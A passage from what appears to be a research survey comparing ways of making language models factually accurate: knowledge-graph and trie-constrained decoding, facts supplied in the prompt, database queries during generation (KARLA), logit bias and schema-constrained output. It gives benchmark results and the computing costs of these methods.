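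The answers from the Qwen3 models became 56–63% shorter. The score could still rise partly because recall stops counting after K supported claims, so cutting claims beyond K doesn't lower it, even if a reader would have wanted them. Supplying documents raised scores much more than the training did. On biographies, documents raised Qwen3-14B's score from 43.5 to 87.6, while the training raised it to 54.7 without documents and 89.9 with them.

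Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, had models attach a confidence estimate to each claim, so that they could leave out the doubtful ones. They report up to 39.9% better accuracy on biographies with no loss of recall.

In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) let the user choose the level of accuracy. They trained Mistral 7B on biographies after removing the facts it was least sure of. When they asked for complete accuracy, 23.6% of the trained model's biographies contained only supported facts, compared with none from the original model. When they asked for 90% accuracy, only 12.6% reached it. The stricter request probably produced much shorter texts, which are easier to get entirely right. The paper defines informativeness by supported facts relative to length in its introduction but by all facts, right or wrong, in its methods section, so its measure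 doesn't show how much useful content remained.

*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) proposes that a model make a doubtful detail vaguer instead of dropping it. For example, "Parliament moved from Melbourne in the twentieth century" is true and still informative. A graph signal discourages such vaguer wording because it favours the exact date stored in a triple. If that date belongs to a different event, as in the Canberra sentence, the signal replaces a vague but true statement with a wrong date.

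### What nobody has tested

No published study appears to have used atomic-fact checking on text from a 2025 or 2026 model with decoding guided by a knowledge graph or a trie of facts. The evidence for KID in longer text is word overlap and a set of human ratings from 2022. GRAD, Decoding on Graphs and ReFactX were tested mainly on short answers. Shihab and colleagues measured atomic-fact precision on biographies, but they guided decoding with retrieved documents.

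The closest graph method is in *Sample, Align, Synthesize* (2025). It builds a graph from several of the model's own responses to the same prompt, then writes a new response from what they have in common. On two sets of long-form tasks, it balanced precision and the number of supported facts better than the alternatives. But because the graph comes from the model's own responses, it can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

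A proper test of a graph decoder would report the same two numbers and have people check a sample for added details that automatic judges miss. It should also include tasks that need no facts from the graph, because a signal that acts on every token could easily damage abilities that a biography score doesn't measure. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) includes such tasks in its evaluation of a training method, with ten tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and following instructions alongside four tests of hallucination.

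## Comparison with facts in the prompt and with tools, and what decoding methods cost

A system can give a language model the same fact in three ways: as text in the prompt, as the reply to a database query the model sends, or as a change to the next-token probabilities. The first two are easier to set up, and they work with almost any current model. The third needs access to the logits, so it is worth using only if it improves accuracy or guarantees something the others can't. Few experiments compare these methods using the same facts, and most of those use models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

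### Three routes for one fact

To supply the triple (Australia, capital, Canberra), a prompt method puts a sentence stating the fact before the question. With a tool, the model writes a query such as (Australia, capital, ?), and a program runs it and returns "Canberra". A decoding method raises the probability of "Canberra" or rules out the alternatives.

| Route | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
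|---|---|---|
| Fact in the prompt | The model received the fact | The model overlooks the fact or prefers its own answer |
| Tool that returns text | The reply matches the query | The model sends no query or the wrong one, or misreports the reply |
| Tool that copies its reply into the output | The copied words match the query | The query is wrong, or the prose around the copied words is |
| Soft reweighting | The fact affects the probabilities | The model writes something else anyway |
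| Masking | Every masked passage exists in the graph | The passage is irrelevant, or the graph lacks the right one |

None of the routes protects against a false triple.

Strong models still make mistakes with text in the prompt. In *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of four factuality tests from Google, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest overall score but reached only 69.0% on the part that checks answers against supplied documents.

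Even so, a capable model seems to get most of the benefit from reading relevant facts, since the mask in Decoding on Graphs added only a few points once the graph was in the prompt. Older and smaller models used the prompt less well in tests of the 2022 RAG system and KAPING.

### KARLA: a database query in the middle of a sentence

*KARLA* (Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) compares several ways of giving the same Qwen3 models facts from one knowledge base, YAGO. Its own method trains the model to send queries while it writes, and adds one new token to the vocabulary for each of 99 relations. To state Australia's capital, the model writes the token for that relation and then "Australia" between two markers. Generation pauses while an entity linker matches the name to an entry in YAGO. A program then inserts "Canberra" and a short description of it, and the model continues the sentence.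 If YAGO has no answer, the program inserts a failure token and the model relies on what it learned in training.

KARLA therefore overrides the model's choice completely, as a mask with only one permitted continuation would, instead of changing the probability of "Canberra". But when a query has several answers, KARLA picks one at random, while a mask lets the model choose. Using single tokens for relations also stops the model from inventing them. When models wrote relations as ordinary text, up to 11% of the relations didn't exist in the database.

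GPT-5 mini wrote about 37,000 training paragraphs from sampled triples, with the queries already in place. The training objective skipped the words that came from the database, which put less pressure on the model to memorise them. Training also replaced one database reply in ten with the failure token, to teach the model how to continue without an answer.

The table shows accuracy on PopQA's questions about obscure entities and atomic-fact precision on 100 biographies, for the smallest and largest of the four models.

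| How the model gets facts | PopQA, 0.6B | PopQA, 8B | Biographies, 0.6B | Biographies, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 16.4 | 27.3 | 22.8 | 26.4 |
| Untrained model told how to query | 15.4 | 35.7 | 24.4 | 32.2 |
| Entity's triples in the prompt | 54.5 | 58.7 | 53.1 | 58.2 |
| KARLA | 78.6 | 80.6 | 53.0 | 57.3 |
| KARLA without entity descriptions | 56.0 | 66.4 | 24.5 | 38.7 |
| KARLA with an empty database | 17.7 | 27.2 | 23.2 | 35.9 |

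On PopQA, KARLA beat triples in the prompt by 22 to 25 points at every model size. KARLA found most of the answers in the database, so the models given triples in the prompt must have missed many answers that the prompt contained. On biographies, the two methods were about equal. KARLA did better at only one of the four sizes, although Crespin and colleagues write that it outperforms the prompt on both tests. It did make more claims per biography, which counts in its favour, but more than 40% of those claims had no support even with the database. Only about a fifth of the tokens in the researchers' own test paragraphs came from the database, and the model has to write the rest itself.

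Much of KARLA's lead over the prompt on PopQA depends on the entity descriptions. Without them, the lead shrinks to between 1.5 and 11 points. The descriptions seem to help the model decide what to look up. They probably don't give away the answers, because with an empty database the scores fell to about the level of the untrained models.

Training confounds this comparison because KARLA models were trained to use YAGO, while the models that read triples or received querying instructions were not. Small models without such training are also poor at using tools. On biographies, they typically sent one query and then wrote from memory, so their results are weak evidence about today's leading models. A fairer comparison would also train a model to read triples from the prompt.

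The clearest difference between KARLA and putting facts in the prompt came from a test with deliberately false facts. The test gave each of 400 entities all the facts of another entity of the same type, so that Paris might get London's population and area, and asked 1,072 questions about them. With the 4-billion-parameter model, KARLA gave the database's answer 96.1% of the time, against 87.3% with the triples in the prompt. For the most popular quarter of entities, where the model's own knowledge is strongest, the gap widened to 95.6% against 77.8%. This is a good reason to bypass the model when a fact has changed, though KARLA would repeat real errors in the database about as often.

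KARLA needs more training before it can use a new relation, and it can't yet combine several lookups into one query. Its models are worse at predicting ordinary text that contains no queries than models trained on the same paragraphs in plain form. The researchers replaced ambiguous names in PopQA with Wikipedia titles, which made entity linking easier than it would be with real questions.

No published experiment appears to compare KARLA with a masked decoder on the same facts. ReFactX would be the natural masked decoder to test because it needs no training and, like KARLA, looks up one fact at a time in a very large knowledge base.

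### How accurate leading models already are

Leading models now recall far more facts than the models used in most decoding experiments. When Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) released SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 short factual questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score, an F1 of 55.6. By December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) had reported accuracy from memory of 54.5% for that model and 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Newer models have probably scored higher.

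Anthropic uses different questions, so its figures aren't comparable with Google's. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, that model answered 60.1% of hard questions correctly without search and was unsure about 12.9%, which leaves 27% wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 got 41% right. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, reports that the model declines less often than Mythos 5 and so gives more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score, correct answers minus incorrect ones, is slightly lower, though the difference is within the margin of error. Some of the remaining problem is therefore knowing when to answer. Unlike a bonus on a few tokens, a lookup that finds nothing gives the model a reason to decline.

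Web search adds only a few points on some tests. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026), a benchmark of knowledge across many academic disciplines, tested five frontier models with and without their providers' own search tools. Search raised all five scores by 1.50 to 5.17 points, with no limit on the number of searches. It should help more on simple questions about obscure people or recent events, because the answer is often a single fact on a web page.

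A decoding method has fewer wrong answers to fix in a stronger model and more right answers to break. At the invented rates used earlier, a method that fixes 30% of wrong answers and breaks 10% of right ones would add six points to a model that is right 60% of the time, 1.2 points at 72.1%, and nothing at 75%. A better signal would break fewer answers, but we can't assume that a gain measured on Llama 3.1 8B would hold for a frontier model.

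The largest models in the masking experiments were Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, and many other decoding tests used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. Decoding methods therefore look most useful for small models that run on cheap hardware, for private facts that no model has seen, and for facts that have changed since training. KARLA's smallest model scored 78.6 on PopQA, while the 8-billion-parameter model scored 27.3 using only what it learned in training, so a good database can compensate for having far fewer parameters.

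### What providers let a user change

Checking a trie before every token requires access to the logits or a way to run custom code that changes them. Anyone who runs an open model has both. Customers of hosted models can usually do no more than apply a fixed bias to chosen tokens and restrict output to a schema (a description of the permitted format).

A token bias is a fixed number that the provider adds to a token's logit throughout a response. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (Cohen, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) cites documentation for this setting, consulted in May 2026, from OpenAI, Microsoft Azure, Fireworks AI and two programs for running open models. Even where the setting is documented, it may not work with every model a provider offers.

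Cohen and colleagues tested how much a fixed bias can do. They began with the ideal correction, which gives each candidate token v this bonus:

b(v) = ln Pr(the answer turns out correct | the text so far, then v)

This has the same form as the correction Nie and colleagues derived for masks, with "correct" in place of "valid". The ideal bonus changes with the text, so a fixed vector can match it only if each token is equally helpful everywhere. They estimated the best fixed vector by sampling many answers from the model, finding the tokens in the correct ones, and giving more weight to tokens the model had given low probability. This requires the probabilities of the sampled tokens as well as the text.

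They tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B, with greedy decoding:

| Test | Questions | No bias | Fixed bias | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 30.3% | 33.1% | – |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 45 | 22.2% | 28.9% | 31.1% |

The gain on MATH is larger than chance would explain. The GPQA gain is three questions out of 45, with a margin of error of about 13 points either way. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the bias added less than a point.

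The bias mostly favoured digits, mathematical formatting and tokens that end an answer, and it discouraged digressions. Cohen and colleagues say that it cannot supply the right content for a particular question. This is a severe limitation for facts, because a bias that raises "Canberra" enough to correct an answer about Australia raises it just as much in an answer about France. A user who knows that the question is about Australia could send a different bias with each request, but choosing that bias already requires most of the steps needed to answer the question. A user could also request one token at a time and change the bias between requests, but a 200-token answer would then take 200 requests.

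Schema-constrained output is more useful, because many schemas can include a closed list of permitted strings, which the provider enforces with a real mask. In February and March 2026, Xu and Bouyarmane found that OpenAI allowed 1,000 values in a list and that Google's Gemini failed at about 120. Anthropic stopped preparing a schema after 180 seconds, which Xu and Bouyarmane estimate allows a few hundred values. The providers may have changed these limits since.

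Fifty one-hop facts about an entity would fit within any of these limits, but the 2,500 two-hop paths in the earlier example would exceed all three. Decoding on Graphs would suit such a service better because it needs far fewer permitted strings at each step, but each step would need its own request. The user also couldn't run beam search unless the provider returned token probabilities, and beam search corrects much of the distortion that a mask causes.

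That distortion can be large. When Xu and Bouyarmane had Qwen3-8B sort user requests into the 150 categories of the CLINC150 dataset, a mask lowered its accuracy from 72.4% to 63.0%. When the model first reasoned freely and the mask applied only to the final label, accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 61.0% for the same procedure without a mask. On three other classification datasets, the mask left this model's accuracy unchanged or improved it. Letting the model reason first is therefore better when its answer must come from a closed list.

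### What each token costs

Once a decoder knows which tokens are allowed, blocking the others takes about 31 microseconds whatever the method. The time needed to find the allowed tokens varies much more. Xu and Bouyarmane compared their character trie with two general tools for structured output, XGrammar and LLGuidance:

| Method | Preparing 1,000 strings | Preparing 10,000 strings | Finding allowed tokens, per step |
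|---|---|---|---|
| Character trie | 33 ms | 40 ms | 0.65 µs |
| XGrammar | 75 ms | 239 ms | 6 µs |
| LLGuidance | 3 ms | 24 ms | 85–141 µs |

For one user, all of these are negligible compared with the model's roughly 10 milliseconds per token. The difference matters when a server handles many users at once, because the graphics chip processes them all in one pass while the ordinary processor computes a separate mask for each. With 128 requests, the trie took 0.1% as long to find the masks as the model took for its pass, XGrammar took 7.8% and LLGuidance took 37%. With 256 requests, a server using the trie completed 219 requests per second, against 7.5 with XGrammar. Faster lookups explain only about a factor of seven. The rest comes from a simpler connection to the serving software, which the trie can use because its masks are ready in advance. LLGuidance is still a sensible choice when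 the list is short and changes with every question, as it would for facts about one entity.

Much larger tries need a different design. *Vectorizing the Trie* describes a system that YouTube uses to restrict video recommendations to 20 million recent videos. An ordinary trie in the main processor's memory added 31.3 milliseconds per step, more than twice the time the 3-billion-parameter model needed, because the accelerator had to wait for each reply. The new design numbers every point in the trie and stores the tokens allowed at each point, and the points they lead to, in one long table on the accelerator. It always reads a fixed number of entries and ignores the surplus, so the accelerator can run the same instructions every time. This added 0.033 milliseconds per step, or 0.25% of the model's own time.

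The ordinary trie added 1.56 milliseconds. A faster alternative checks only the model's 50 most probable tokens, so it would miss any correct token ranked lower.

The YouTube design takes about 90 megabytes per million videos. At that rate, the 800 million facts in ReFactX would need 72 gigabytes, nearly all the memory of an 80-gigabyte Nvidia A100. The real figure would probably be higher, because most facts written as text are longer than the eight-token video identifiers. The identifiers also use a vocabulary of only 2,048 tokens, so the system can keep a table of every possible pair of first two tokens. With a vocabulary of 128,000, that table would have 16 billion entries. ReFactX's database on disk, which added about a millisecond per token, looks more practical for a whole knowledge base.

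Beam search can add more overhead than the mask. A server with 1,800 beams and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens produces about a gigabyte of scores at each step, nearly all for forbidden tokens. In the LinkedIn system, Jhaveri and colleagues avoided storing these scores by building the trie into the model's output stage, which multiplied throughput by 1.21 on one task and 1.50 on another. Letting all the beams share one copy of the prompt multiplied it by 2.52 and 1.50, and the two changes together multiplied it by 4.23 and 2.37. Their trie supports only identifiers of exactly three tokens, so it can't store facts as text. Sharing the prompt could still help any method that uses beams, such as GCR, whose running time rose more than fivefold between one beam and twenty.

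Putting facts in the prompt and calling tools have drawbacks too. Facts in the prompt take up tokens. At 20 tokens per triple, the 120 triples that Decoding on Graphs supplied for some questions would add 2,400 tokens. A tool call interrupts generation and often needs an entity linker. KARLA's linker uses a 1.7-billion-parameter model to choose among ten candidates, so KARLA's smallest version depends on a linker nearly three times its size. Taking the first candidate instead changed PopQA accuracy by only about one point, but the names in that test were already unambiguous.
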